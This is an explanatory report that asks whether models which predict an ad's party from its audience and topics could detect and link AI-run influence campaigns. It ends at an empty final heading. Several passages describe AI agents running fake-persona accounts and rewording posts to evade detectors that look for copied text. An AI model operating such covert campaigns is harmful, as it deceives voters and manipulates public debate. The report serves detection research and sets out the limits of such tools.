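# Can models that identify a campaign's author from its audience and topics detect AI-run influence operations?

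## What it means to identify who is behind a campaign

Some political campaigns on social media do not name the people who run them. A company, a government office or a few activists can open dozens of accounts, each with an invented owner, and use them to argue for one cause as if the accounts were unconnected. Platforms, governments and researchers look for such networks, and increasingly for ones in which AI writes the posts or operates the accounts.

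The idea of connecting accounts like these by whom they reach and what they talk about comes from ordinary party advertising. Capozzi (2025), in *The direct democracy paradox*, trained a simple model that could often identify which Swiss party had placed an ad from the ad's audience and topics alone. When the operators are hidden, audience and topics can help investigators decide which accounts to examine first. But no published test found so far shows that they can establish a common operator, meaning the organisation or person that controls a set of accounts, whoever the client is.

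### Detection, linking and attribution

Suppose a region is about to vote on a wind farm, and five accounts post against it. They claim to be a retired teacher, a young mother, a gym owner, a student and a local news page. A moderator notices that the teacher's portrait is computer-generated, and that the teacher, the mother and the news page all appeared in the same week. Noticing that an operation exists is called detection, and it doesn't establish which other accounts belong to the operation.

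Linking means grouping accounts under one operator. Suppose the platform's login records trace the teacher, the mother and the news page to a single office. The gym owner is fake too, but a different firm runs that account. The student is real and dislikes turbines. A correct linking groups the first three accounts together, puts the gym owner in a separate group, and leaves the student ungrouped.

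Attribution means naming the campaign's operator, for example by showing that the office running it belongs to a particular public relations firm. (In advertising, "attribution" means crediting a sale to the ads that came before it.) Who hired the firm is a separate question that may need quite different evidence.

All five accounts share a topic, and they may well share an audience. A model that relies on topic and audience would therefore tend to mistakenly group the student and the gym owner with the other three.

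Investigators often complete one of these tasks without the next. The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025 and left 65% of them unattributed, although those incidents showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Its analysts use the term "Information Manipulation Set" for a collection of behaviours, tools and resources that they presume to come from one actor, who may be unknown.

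Attribution can be more or less specific. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels. At the lowest, investigators can only place the actors in a country. At a higher level, they can link individuals to an organisation, or the organisation to a government. At the most specific, they can name the people who did the work and the authority they worked under.

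Smith and colleagues also sort the evidence into three types. Technical evidence includes traces such as domain registrations, IP addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns how the campaign operates, such as how quickly one account repeats another. Contextual evidence covers what the messages say, when they appear, who benefits and whom they seem to address. Topics and apparent target audience are therefore contextual evidence, which Smith and colleagues consider "more interpretive" than technical evidence. They say financial records are often the strongest sign of who controls a campaign, but are also the hardest evidence to get without help from a platform or a court.

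A statistical model would improve on an analyst's impression of the audience by replacing it with a measurement that other people can repeat. That measurement would still be less direct evidence of who ran the campaign than a login record.

### How much of the work AI does

Smith and colleagues define an influence operation broadly, as coordinated activity that aims to change what an audience thinks or does, to the influencer's benefit. A public-health poster campaign could nearly qualify. The term usually has a narrower meaning, an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it.

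Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, with fake accounts at their centre. The posts don't have to be false. A network of fake accounts that shares only accurate weather reports and accurate complaints about the government could still fall under the definition. Meta says it removes each network as a whole rather than piece by piece, so it matters which accounts its investigators link together. They could miss an account and leave the operator able to use it, or link the student to the network by mistake and remove her account a week before the vote.

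"AI-enabled" can describe very different amounts of automation, and it helps to separate three degrees:

- **AI writes content.** People decide what to say and where, and use a language model to draft it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, mentions a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, who produced articles in bulk this way.
- **AI automates a step.** Software takes over one stage, such as translating each article into ten languages and sending out the results, while staff handle the rest.
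- **AI agents run accounts.** An agent is a language model that can operate software and complete tasks on its own. Here agents create the content and work the accounts, with little human direction for each action.

An "AI-run operation" is the last of these. In 2026, US officials described networks whose AI agents handled every stage, from opening the accounts to coordinating the messages, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). The same officials, along with researchers, called the campaigns crude.

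*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous AI swarms conducting influence operations at scale. It distinguishes four levels of automation: AI-assisted writing, synthetic personas under human direction, agents that adapt a campaign with reduced supervision, and, at the top, swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. An operation can count as AI-run well below the top level, and people may still set its aim, choose the target country and pay for it.

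The degree of automation affects who chooses a campaign's audience and topics. If people use AI only to help with writing, they still choose both, so their habits might show in those choices. Agents that track engagement can change their messages or targets during the campaign, so a profile based on one month's activity may be a poor guide to the next.

### Audience, topics, and who chose them

An audience profile describes the people an ad or account reaches, such as by age, gender and place. Much of this information is public for political ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's Ad Library, an archive of such ads, breaks down each ad's views by gender and by seven age bands.

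A topic mix is the share of an advertiser's or account's output on each subject. The invented news page might give 60% of its posts to the wind farm, 25% to crime and 15% to football, while the gym owner gives 10% to the wind farm and the rest to fitness. An analyst can write profiles and mixes as lists of numbers, then compare two accounts using arithmetic.

The comparison is harder to interpret because both the advertiser and the platform shape the audience. Targeting is the audience the advertiser selects, say women over 45 in one town. Delivery is the audience the platform shows the ad to, and its system selects people who are likely to be interested. The public figures describe the combined result of targeting and delivery. *Facebook Ads* (2020), a study of Italian ads about migration, could not separate the advertiser's choices from the platform's, and Capozzi met the same limit in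 the Swiss data five years later.

An advertiser's audience also changes with the subject of its ads. *Clandestino or Rifugiato?* (Capozzi, 2021) found that an ad from an Italian anti-immigration party was 24% more likely to reach a male user when it dealt with migration than when it did not. The parties may have targeted those ads at men, or Facebook's system may have delivered them to more men on its own. The published data are consistent with both explanations.

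If an ad's audience depends heavily on how the platform delivers it, two unconnected advertisers could reach similar audiences because they advertise on the same subject, and one operator advertising on two subjects could reach two different audiences. A match on both topic and audience may therefore provide less than two independent pieces of evidence that two accounts are linked. The audience for ordinary unpaid posts comes from followers, shares and the platform's ranking of the feed, not from the kind of targeting advertisers use.

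### Reading the scores

Researchers usually have a model give each account a score, with higher meaning more suspicious, and then report how well the scores separate known operation accounts from genuine ones. The most common summary is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen operation account scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

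An AUC measures how well a model ranks accounts, but a moderator has to decide which accounts to act on, and so must choose a threshold and flag every account that scores above it. Recall is the share of true cases that are flagged, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. Both depend on the threshold. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of true cases among all cases examined.

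The counts below are made up. They describe one model at one threshold, where it catches 80% of operation accounts and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones.

| | Balanced test | Larger sample |
|---|---|---|
| Operation accounts | 100 | 100 |
| Genuine accounts | 100 | 9,900 |
| Base rate | 50% | 1% |
| Operation accounts flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 5 | 495 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
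| Precision | 94% | 14% |

The model is identical in both columns. In the larger sample six of every seven flagged accounts belong to innocent people, simply because there are so many more innocent people to be wrong about. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% for precision in the right-hand column to reach even 50% with the same recall.

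A model can have a high AUC even if most of the accounts it flags are innocent. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the model in the table has an AUC of about 0.96. It would be very useful for deciding whom a human investigator should look at first, because it narrows 10,000 accounts to 575 that include 80 of the 100 culprits. But using it to suspend accounts automatically would do serious harm, because 495 of those 575 suspensions would be wrong.

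Research samples rarely reveal the real base rate. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) studied 12,064 users of the discussion site Reddit. Reddit had linked 99 of them, or 0.8%, to Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake accounts. That share is far from an even split, but it describes the sample the researchers assembled, not Reddit as a whole.

Linking is harder still because it means judging pairs of accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs. If one operator controls 100 of the accounts, 4,950 of those pairs are true links, or roughly one in ten thousand. A false-alarm rate that a moderator could tolerate when judging single accounts would produce millions of false links.

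### Why investigators look beyond wording

For years, a good way to detect a network of fake accounts was to look for repeated text. The accounts pasted the same sentences, often within minutes of each other, because paying people to write new ones cost money. A language model removes most of that cost. It can write one argument in the voices of a teacher, a mother and a news page, then reword it the next day. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, point out that detection generally depends on accounts behaving too much alike to be independent. They expect AI agents with varied language and posting rhythms to evade tools built for "copy-paste" bots.

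Investigators have responded by looking for traits that are harder to change. Schneider and colleagues model the sequence of actions an account takes and ignore what it writes. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, use only the timing and type of each action, reasoning that an operation can change its personas more easily than its working hours. Their results also show why the three tasks need separate tests, because scores that distinguished operations from ordinary users did not consistently identify the specific operation.

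Audience and topics also seem to be things an operator can't change without giving up the campaign. Someone who wants to stop the wind farm has to reach people who can vote on it and eventually has to mention it, however much the wording varies.

There are still reasons to doubt that audience and topics can identify an operator. Tian and Rizoiu class topics, like names and personas, as easy to change, because an operation may present different ones on each platform. EEAS, which found AI in 27% of the incidents it recorded in 2025, describes some operators using AI to keep up a steady stream of material even without a clearly defined target. Such an operation may have no distinctive audience to find.

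The deeper problem is that a campaign's audience and topics come mostly from its cause, while a work schedule or a payment trail comes from the organisation that does the work. The student with the real objection to turbines has the same cause as the firm with the fake teacher, so the two can have similar audiences and topics.

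## The Swiss study that predicted a party from an ad's audience and topics

Capozzi posted the Swiss study in December 2025 and revised it a month later. It is mainly about how heavily parties and other groups advertise on Facebook and Instagram before Switzerland's frequent referendums, and whether the side with more advertising tends to win. The party classifier is a smaller part of the study, and Capozzi built it to measure how much the parties' campaigns differed. There were no hidden advertisers to find, and some choices that suit this purpose would be odd in a detection tool.

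### Collecting and labelling the ads

The ads came from Meta's Ad Library. A search there requires either an advertiser's name or a keyword, so Capozzi used German, French and Italian words about voting, such as "wählen" (to vote), "referendum" and "campagne électorale". The searches returned 40,044 ads published between 2021 and 2025, and Capozzi kept 34,559 of them. An ad that attacked a wind farm without mentioning a vote would probably not have turned up.

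Capozzi then hand-labelled the pages that placed the ads. The study covers six parties: the Social Democrats (SP) and the Greens (GRÜNE) on the left, the Green Liberals (GLP) and Die Mitte ("The Centre") in the middle, the centre-right Liberals (FDP), and the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP). Together they placed about 14,100 ads.

For the classifier, Capozzi used only election-related ads from the month before the federal election of 22 October 2023. The parties may well have been easiest to tell apart that month, because in a general election each party can talk about whatever it likes. Before a referendum, everyone has to talk about the question on the ballot, so topics ought to be much less useful for identifying the party. The data span 14 referendum dates, but Capozzi reports no classifier for the referendum ads.

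### How the model turns an ad into a party

The model receives two kinds of information about each ad. The audience information gives the share of the ad's impressions (appearances on somebody's screen) that went to each combination of age band and gender. For example, women aged 25 to 34 might account for 12% of an ad's impressions.

For the topic part, a model gave each ad up to three keywords. Capozzi grouped the 739 different keywords into 25 topics, such as "Housing & Rent" and "Immigration & Asylum". Each topic became a yes-or-no entry, so an ad about rents and wages would have a 1 for housing, a 1 for the economy and a 0 everywhere else.

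All of this describes a single ad. The party's overall topic mix never enters the calculation directly.

The classifier itself is a multinomial logistic regression, one of the simplest methods for choosing among several answers. It computes a score for each party by adding up the ad's features, each multiplied by a number that the model has learned for that party. A formula called the softmax then turns the six scores into probabilities:

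P(party k | ad i) = exp(aₖ + bₖ·xᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(aⱼ + bⱼ·xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the list of features of ad i, bₖ is the list of learned numbers for party k, and aₖ is a constant that raises or lowers that party's score for every ad. The sum in the denominator runs over all six parties, so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an ad about immigration gets a score of 2 for the SVP, 1 for the FDP and 0 for each of the others. The formula then gives a probability of 52% for the SVP, 19% for the FDP and 7% for each of the other four parties.

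Training means finding the values of a and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σᵢ wᵢ log P(true party of ad i | ad i)

The weight wᵢ reflects the ad's impressions, so an ad with 100,000 impressions influences the model as much as a hundred ads with 1,000 each. This makes sense for studying what voters saw, but it would be a poor choice for finding small advertisers, because errors on their ads count for very little in training.

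### What the scores were

Capozzi trained the model three times, once with audience features, once with topic features and once with both. Each AUC below measures how well the model separates one party's ads from those of the other five. The recall and precision figures are for the version trained on both kinds of features, where the model's prediction is the party with the highest probability.

| Party | AUC, audience | AUC, topics | AUC, both | Recall | Precision |
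|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVP | 0.748 | 0.804 | 0.869 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| GRÜNE | 0.728 | 0.775 | 0.857 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| SP | 0.661 | 0.776 | 0.816 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| GLP | 0.653 | 0.736 | 0.795 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| FDP | 0.685 | 0.710 | 0.792 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Die Mitte | 0.632 | 0.722 | 0.759 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

Topics predicted every party better than audience did, because some parties dominated the advertising on certain subjects. The SVP's ads received 80% of the six parties' ad impressions on immigration and 78% of those on national security. The FDP's received 96% of those on "Media & Information", which covers subjects like disinformation and cancel culture. Political scientists call it issue ownership when parties keep returning to the subjects on which voters already trust them. An account with an invented owner has no such reputation, so there is less reason to expect it to keep to a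 few subjects.

The audiences differed less. Across the whole dataset, men accounted for 57% of the SVP's impressions, compared with 49% for all other ads. For the Greens, the figures were 44% and 52%. Capozzi measured age differences with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average number of years one age distribution must shift to match another. The Greens' audience differed by 3.5 years from that of all other ads, the SVP's by 2.4 and the FDP's by 0.2.

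Capozzi writes that the model "can accurately predict the author of an advertisement". That is generous, because the published recall and precision figures together imply that the model's top choice was right about half the time. Always guessing the most common party would have been right roughly a quarter of the time, so the model did learn something. But when it named the FDP, it was wrong more often than right.

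### How Die Mitte can score 0.76 and almost never be the answer

For Die Mitte, the model has an AUC of 0.759, meaning it ranks the party's ads above other parties' ads fairly well. But its recall is 0.08, meaning it identifies only about one in twelve of the party's ads.

Two invented ads show how AUC and recall can differ. For an ad that Die Mitte placed, the model gives the SVP a probability of 32%, the FDP 24%, Die Mitte 20%, the SP 12%, the Greens 8% and the GLP 4%. For an ad that the Greens placed, it gives Die Mitte 5%. The pair counts as a success in the AUC because Die Mitte's probability is higher for its own ad than for the Greens' ad. Die Mitte's ad still counts as a failure in recall because the model gives the SVP the highest probability.

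The model assigned 32% of Die Mitte's ads to the SVP, 24% to the FDP, 18% to the SP and 13% to the Greens. Capozzi attributes this to overlap with other parties, which fits the topic data. Die Mitte did not dominate any of the main topics. Its largest share of the parties' impressions on a main topic was 33%, for business and regulation, where the SVP had the same share.

Die Mitte's small share of the ads probably made the model's errors worse. The published figures imply that the party placed only about a tenth of the ads in the test. When an ad could come from several parties, such a model tends to predict whichever is more common in its training data. The model assigned Die Mitte about a fifth as many ads as the party had placed, and the SVP about one and a half times as many as it had placed.

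Anyone who needed to find Die Mitte's ads could ignore the model's top choice, sort all the ads by the probability the model gave Die Mitte, and read from the top. With an AUC of 0.76, this would be faster than reading the ads in random order, but the list would still be long and include a great many ads from other parties.

### An answer for every ad

The six probabilities add up to 1 for any ad, so the model will split the total among the six Swiss parties even if the ad comes from a trade union, a farmers' association or a foreign government. A high probability doesn't rule out an outside author. An ad about immigration seen mostly by older men would get a high probability for the SVP, whoever had paid for it.

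The model is a closed-set classifier, so it must assign every ad to one of the six parties. Capozzi's dataset also allows a harder test, because ads from outside those parties drew about half of its 560 million impressions. Adding a "none of these" answer and measuring how many of the outside ads the model still assigned to a party would have helped show how useful it is against unknown advertisers.

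The parties also advertised under their own names, and they want voters to know whose ads they are seeing. The study therefore measures how distinctive advertisers are when they want to be recognised, whereas an operator trying to pass for five unrelated people has the opposite incentive.

Capozzi doesn't describe a held-out test set, meaning ads kept out of training and used only to check the result. If the model was scored on the same ads it learned from, the scores measure how well it fits those ads, and it would probably do worse on new ones. The gain from combining audience and topics would also need checking, since extra features nearly always improve the fit to training data, even when they carry no useful information.

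With some forty inputs and a simple formula, the model has limited room to memorise. Repeated ads are a bigger concern.

Bär, Pierri and colleagues point out in *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* that an advertiser can buy the same ad many times, and that each purchase appears as a separate entry. If some copies are in the training data and others are in the test data, a model can score well by recognising the ad.

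It is safer to keep whole pages out of training and test the model only on those. Capozzi does not describe doing this. The separation matters for detection because a newly opened account is always a page that was not in the training data.

### How much of the audience is Meta's doing

Researchers can't separate a party's targeting from Meta's delivery using the Swiss data. Bär and colleagues did so for the 2021 German federal election by using a second dataset that listed each ad's targeting settings.

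They compared the audience each party had selected with the one it reached, across 81,549 ads and more than 1.1 billion impressions. Every party reached a younger audience than it had targeted, except the far-right AfD, which reached an older one. The gap between the targeted and actual age distributions ranged from 4.6 years for the Social Democrats to 6.4 for the Greens. Even the smallest gap was larger than the biggest age difference between a Swiss party and the rest of the Swiss ads, which was 3.5 years. The countries and the comparisons differ, but delivery can shift an audience's age by more than the differences that set Swiss parties apart.

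If every party's audience shifted equally from the one it targeted, the differences between parties would remain. In Germany the shifts were unequal, most obviously for gender. The AfD reached about 13% more men than it had targeted, while the Greens reached 5% more women and 8% fewer men. The AfD draws more of its support from men and the Greens from women, so each audience shifted towards the party's existing voters.

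So Meta's ad delivery may well make a party easier to predict. It doesn't help identify an operator, because Meta's system could deliver a similar ad from someone else in the same way.

Ad prices also differ between parties. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Muhammad Ali and colleagues, who found that Facebook could charge two political advertisers very different amounts to reach the same people at the same time, depending on whether the politician's leaning matched the audience's. In Germany, Bär and colleagues found that the AfD got 203 impressions per euro and the Greens got 36, although differences in targeting may explain some of the gap. In a model that weights ads by impressions, as the Swiss one does, a euro spent by the AfD would count more than five times as much as one spent by the Greens.

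These findings cover Meta's system in 2021 and earlier. Meta has changed its targeting options several times since, and the size of the effects today could be quite different.

### What the Ad Library contains

Besides the breakdown by age and gender, the Library gives each political ad's content, page and sponsor, its start and stop dates, where its viewers were, and whether it ran on Facebook, Instagram or both. It gives spending and impressions only as ranges. Researchers usually take the midpoint, so any weight based on impressions is an estimate. A person who sees an ad five times counts five times in its audience profile.

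Information about targeting is harder to get. Bär and colleagues used Meta's Ad Targeting Dataset, which covers political ads published after 3 August 2020 and is open only to researchers Meta approves. For each ad, it lists the targeting settings, including age, gender, location, interests, behaviours and employers. It also records whether the advertiser uploaded a list of specific people to reach (a "custom audience") or asked Meta to find people similar to an existing group (a "lookalike audience").

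The public Library has included some targeting data since 2022, but only as totals for each advertiser. Sapiezynski and colleagues give the example of an advertiser with two ads and two targeted interests, the broadcaster NPR and the reality show *Duck Dynasty*. The totals don't show whether each ad targeted one interest or both ads targeted both. According to Votta (2026), by early 2026 the Library offered these data for windows of 7, 30 and 90 days, with a delay of a few days.

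Sapiezynski and colleagues found that ads not classed as political stayed in Meta's Ad Library only while they were running, with no figures on budget, targeting or delivery. If an operator doesn't declare an ad as political and Meta fails to recognise it as such, a classifier may therefore have no audience profile to use.

### Trying the same evidence in other countries

Even within Switzerland, a party's audience can differ by language region. The FDP's ads reached a fairly even mix of men and women in the German-speaking cantons but a clearly more male audience in the French-speaking ones. The SP's ads reached a balanced audience in the French-speaking cantons and a strongly female one in the Italian-speaking cantons. A model trained on one language region would therefore learn some patterns that don't hold in another.

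Capozzi, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *The Thin Ideology of Populist Advertising on Facebook*. They collected 44,949 ads that 39 parties placed in Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain and Poland before the 2019 European Parliament election. Their models predicted whether the party behind an ad was populist, far-right, far-left or Eurosceptic. This is easier than naming the party, since several parties can share a type.

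One set of models used only the audience, described by the share of viewers in each of 14 groups (seven age bands for each of two genders). The team trained a separate model for each country and party type, and tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the ads and testing on the remaining tenth, until every tenth had been tested. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. Populist, far-right and Eurosceptic ads were mostly distinguishable, with scores of 0.64 or more. Far-left ads were harder to distinguish, as were German far-right ads, of which the data included only 20, all from the AfD.

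The team then trained models on four countries and tested them on the fifth, and most of the scores were low. In Poland, for example, populist parties reached more women than other parties did, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere, so a model that linked populists with men based on the other four countries would have made errors there.

The two tests may also differ because cross-validation by ad allows ads from one page to appear in both training and testing, which can inflate the score. The test across countries avoids this, because every page in the fifth country is new to the model. We can't tell from these results how much of the drop comes from new countries and how much from new pages, but a tool for finding unknown accounts would have to handle new pages every day.

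Topics varied between countries too. Institutional reform, for instance, was a main subject for populists in the UK but much less so in the other countries. When Capozzi and colleagues predicted populist ads from detailed topics alone, ignoring the country, the AUC was 0.671. A model that used broader topics and allowed for populist ads being more common in some countries reached 0.833. Letting each topic's association with populism vary by country raised that to 0.879. All three figures come from the ads used to fit the models, so they are most useful for comparing the models with each other. A few patterns did hold across countries, such as the tendency of populist, far-right and Eurosceptic parties to advertise more on security and less on the environment.

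More recent evidence suggests that these differences are normal. *Who Do Parties Target?* (Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million ads from 113 national elections in 95 countries between 2020 and 2022. Targeting was nearly universal, but how parties used it depended on each country's institutions, rules and politics. An operator who works in several countries might therefore have a different audience profile in each.

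### When a platform takes targeting options away

An audience profile would be more useful if advertisers kept targeting the same people after a platform changed its rules. In January 2022 Facebook removed targeting options that referred to sensitive subjects, including political affiliation and race. Sapiezynski and colleagues used data on 22,479 advertising accounts to examine what political advertisers did in the month before the US midterm elections that November.

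They suspected that advertisers were using proxies, meaning interests that sound harmless but are much more common in one political or racial group. To measure this, they took voter records from seven southern states and uploaded separate lists of two million Democrats and two million Republicans. Facebook's advertising tools then estimated how many people on each list had a given interest. The researchers calculated a skew from the two shares:

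skew = (Republican share − Democratic share) ÷ (Republican share + Democratic share)

A skew of 1 means that only Republicans had the interest, and a skew of −1 means that only Democrats did. The musician Ted Nugent interested 12.3% of the Republicans and 5.2% of the Democrats, which gives a skew of 0.40. The team repeated the process for white, Black and Hispanic voters.

Advertisers used interests heavily as proxies, although none was perfect. They spent about $3 million on ads that excluded people interested in Nugent and $3.7 million on ads that excluded fans of Kid Rock, another musician who supports the Republicans. They also spent $1.3 million to reach people interested in *Black-ish*, a sitcom with a largely African-American cast. Of the interests that Republican-leaning accounts used, 46.7% were Republican-skewed and targeted, while only 9.6% were Democratic-skewed and targeted.

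This gives some support to the idea that an audience is hard for a campaign to give up, because advertisers who could no longer target a political group directly found another way to reach it. But the study doesn't compare the audiences before and after the change, so it doesn't show that they stayed the same.

The age and gender proxies also reveal little about an ad's targeting. Two ads could reach identical shares of men and women in every age band even if one targeted fans of Ted Nugent and the other excluded them. Data on interests would distinguish those ads, but would not necessarily distinguish advertisers on the same side, who often want the same people. The Republicans in Virginia's House of Delegates targeted users interested in NASCAR racing and deer hunting, and any other conservative group could do the same without any contact with the Republican delegates.

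## Turning a party classifier into a tool for linking accounts

Capozzi's model assigns each ad to one of six known parties, but an investigator looking at the five wind-farm accounts has no such list of operators. The investigator doesn't know how many operators are active, and the one they are looking for may be new. The model therefore has to predict whether two accounts share an operator, rather than which party placed an ad. In principle, it can do this even for operators absent from its training data.

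The design below is hypothetical, but its parts exist elsewhere, mostly in forensic statistics and studies of coordinated accounts. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless attributed to a study.

### One description per account

The Swiss model classifies one ad at a time. A single post is a poor basis for linking accounts, since the news page's football reports look nothing like its posts about turbines. So the analyst first pools everything an account posts over some period, then averages the posts' audiences to get an audience profile and counts their subjects to get a topic mix. Together these two lists of numbers form the account's description, xᵢ.

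Pooling helps because the quirks of single posts average out, but how much it helps depends on whether each post adds new evidence. As an illustration, suppose a model can separate one operator's posts from everyone else's with an AUC of 0.869, the figure the Swiss model reached for SVP ads. Suppose too that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and that within each group the scores of two posts by the same account have a correlation of ρ. The AUC for an average of n posts is then

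AUC(n) = Φ(1.12 × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and 1.12 is the value of z at which that share is 0.869.

| Posts averaged | Independent posts (ρ = 0) | Correlated posts (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 0.974 | 0.915 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.935 |
| 100 | above 0.9999 | 0.943 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.944 |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic, because much the same followers see all of an account's posts. The invented teacher will keep a retired teacher's audience however often she posts. Reading more than ten posts adds almost nothing. Averaging over several of the operator's accounts would help, but the analyst would first need to know which accounts belong to the operator, which is what the tool is meant to find out.

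### What can stand in for an ad audience

The Ad Library's age and gender breakdown has no public equivalent for unpaid posts, so an analyst would need another way to describe whom an account reaches or tries to reach.

| Evidence | What the analyst compares | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | Age, gender and place of the people who saw the posts | The platform, and often the account's owner in summary form |
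| Followers | Which people follow both accounts | The platform, and outsiders where follower lists are public |
| Engagers | Which people like, share or comment on the posts | The platform, and outsiders for public comments and some shares and likes |
| Reply targets | Whose posts the account answers | Anyone, for public replies |
| Groups | Which communities the account posts in | Anyone for public groups, only members for private ones |

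Data on who sees an account's posts would be closest to what the Swiss model used, but outsiders can't get them. It's easier to observe who follows or engages with an account, but an operator can buy followers and engagement, or have its own accounts follow and like one another. The operator also chooses an account's reply targets and groups, so these resemble an advertiser's targeting more than a platform's delivery of ads.

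The most relevant study is about reply targets. *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations* (Pote, Elmas and colleagues, 2025) examined 43 state-sponsored operations that Twitter (now X) had exposed between 2018 and 2021. The operations' accounts had sent 17.9 million replies to 1.76 million users. The study counted a tweet as the target of a coordinated attack if it received at least five replies from an operation's accounts.

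The victims were mostly journalists, news organisations, officials and politicians. A Serbian campaign that supported President Aleksandar Vučić aimed mainly at people in Serbia, while an Egyptian one spread its replies across Saudi Arabia, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Yemen. So a campaign's targets can reveal a good deal about its cause. They may not distinguish two operators with the same cause, because a second firm working for Vučić would presumably have picked many of the same opponents. There is also little data on each victim, since the median target had only one tweet attacked.

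Pote and colleagues then trained a classifier to pick out operation accounts among everyone who replied to the attacked tweets. On data with equal numbers of operation and ordinary accounts, it reached an AUC of 0.97, with precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.92. On data with the real proportions, where operation accounts made up about 0.8% of repliers, a version of the classifier still had an AUC of 0.96, but its precision was 0.70 and its recall 0.72.

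That is a good result at such a low base rate, but it isn't evidence that the choice of targets identifies an operator. None of the classifier's 76 features recorded whom an account had replied to. The most useful features measured how closely an account's replies resembled other people's replies to the same tweet, and AI rewording can weaken that kind of signal. The classifier also separates coordinated accounts from ordinary ones without linking them to a particular operator.

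Some of what the classifier learned was specific to one campaign. A version trained on the Serbian accounts had an F1 score of 0.89 on that campaign but only 0.53 on a Saudi one, though a version trained on a Honduran campaign scored at least 0.89 on every campaign tested. Pote and colleagues warn that activists who organise among themselves may reply in the same way, and recommend that people check every account the classifier flags. They couldn't try the classifier on live conversations because X had changed its rules on sharing data.

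### Scoring a pair of accounts

With a description of each account in hand, the analyst can score two of them together:

sᵢⱼ = log [ p(xᵢ, xⱼ | same operator) ÷ p(xᵢ, xⱼ | different operators) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is a likelihood ratio. If one operator would produce this pair of descriptions 50 times as often as two separate operators would, the ratio is 50 and the score is log 50, or about 3.9. A score of 0 means the pair is equally likely to come from one operator or two, and a negative score is evidence that the operators differ.

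Forensic scientists use the same calculation to judge whether one unknown finger left two fingerprints. Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, call the result a "common source" likelihood ratio. To turn it into a probability, the analyst also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds of a link before looking at the descriptions:

odds of a link after the comparison = likelihood ratio × prior odds

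A likelihood ratio is better than a measure of how alike two accounts are, because some resemblances are much more informative than others. For example, one feature might be the average age of an account's audience, measured in standard deviations from the average for all accounts. Suppose it follows a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.8 between accounts that share an operator and none between accounts that don't. If both audiences are exactly average, the likelihood ratio is only 1.7. If both are two standard deviations older than average, it is 9.9, so the match is stronger evidence of a link. If one is that much older and the other is average, the ratio is about 1/21, which counts against a link.

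The model has to estimate how audience and topics vary together, because multiplying a separate ratio for each would count any overlap twice. Suppose a topic match gives a ratio of 20 and an audience match gives a ratio of 10. If the two were independent, the combined ratio would be 200. But if everyone who posts about turbines reaches the same sort of people, the audience match adds nothing and the combined ratio is still 20. The Italian migration ads suggest that this overlap can be considerable.

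Training a classifier to link accounts takes many examples. These come only from networks that platforms have already exposed, and a fair test has to use operators absent from training. With few examples, an analyst could reduce each pair of accounts to one number, such as the overlap between their topic mixes, and estimate how often each value occurs in linked and unlinked pairs. Boonstra and colleagues show that such a score discards information but still improves decisions on average, as long as the probabilities behind it are right.

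Topics can be divided broadly or finely, and research on ordinary users suggests that broad categories won't be enough. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, split Reddit users' histories in two and tried to match the halves. Using only the list of communities where each user had posted, they could match almost nobody at 90% precision.

In another experiment, language models matched users across communities by the films they had discussed. At 90% precision, the models found 8.5% of the matches overall, 3.1% among users who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% among those with ten or more films in common. So specific interests can identify a person if there are enough of them. But these were real people following their own tastes, whereas an operator can invent a different set of tastes for each account. Every user in the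 experiment also had a match.

### Adding "none of these"

The pair score already allows for two accounts having different operators. An investigator who has found some groups will also want to know whether a new account belongs to any of them, and for that the model needs an explicit "none of these" option. It can work like this:

P(group g | x) = π_g p(x | g) ÷ [π₀ p(x | none) + Σₕ πₕ p(x | h)]

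Here π_g is the probability, before seeing the account's description, that the account belongs to group g, and π₀ is the probability that it belongs to no known group. The sum is over all known groups.

Suppose only one group is known, 1% of accounts belong to it, and the student's description is 50 times as common in that group as among other accounts. Then the probability that she belongs to it is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.99), or 34%. The best answer is "none of these", even though she fits the group very well. A closed-set classifier with the Swiss design would have to put her in a group.

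### Fifty million pairs

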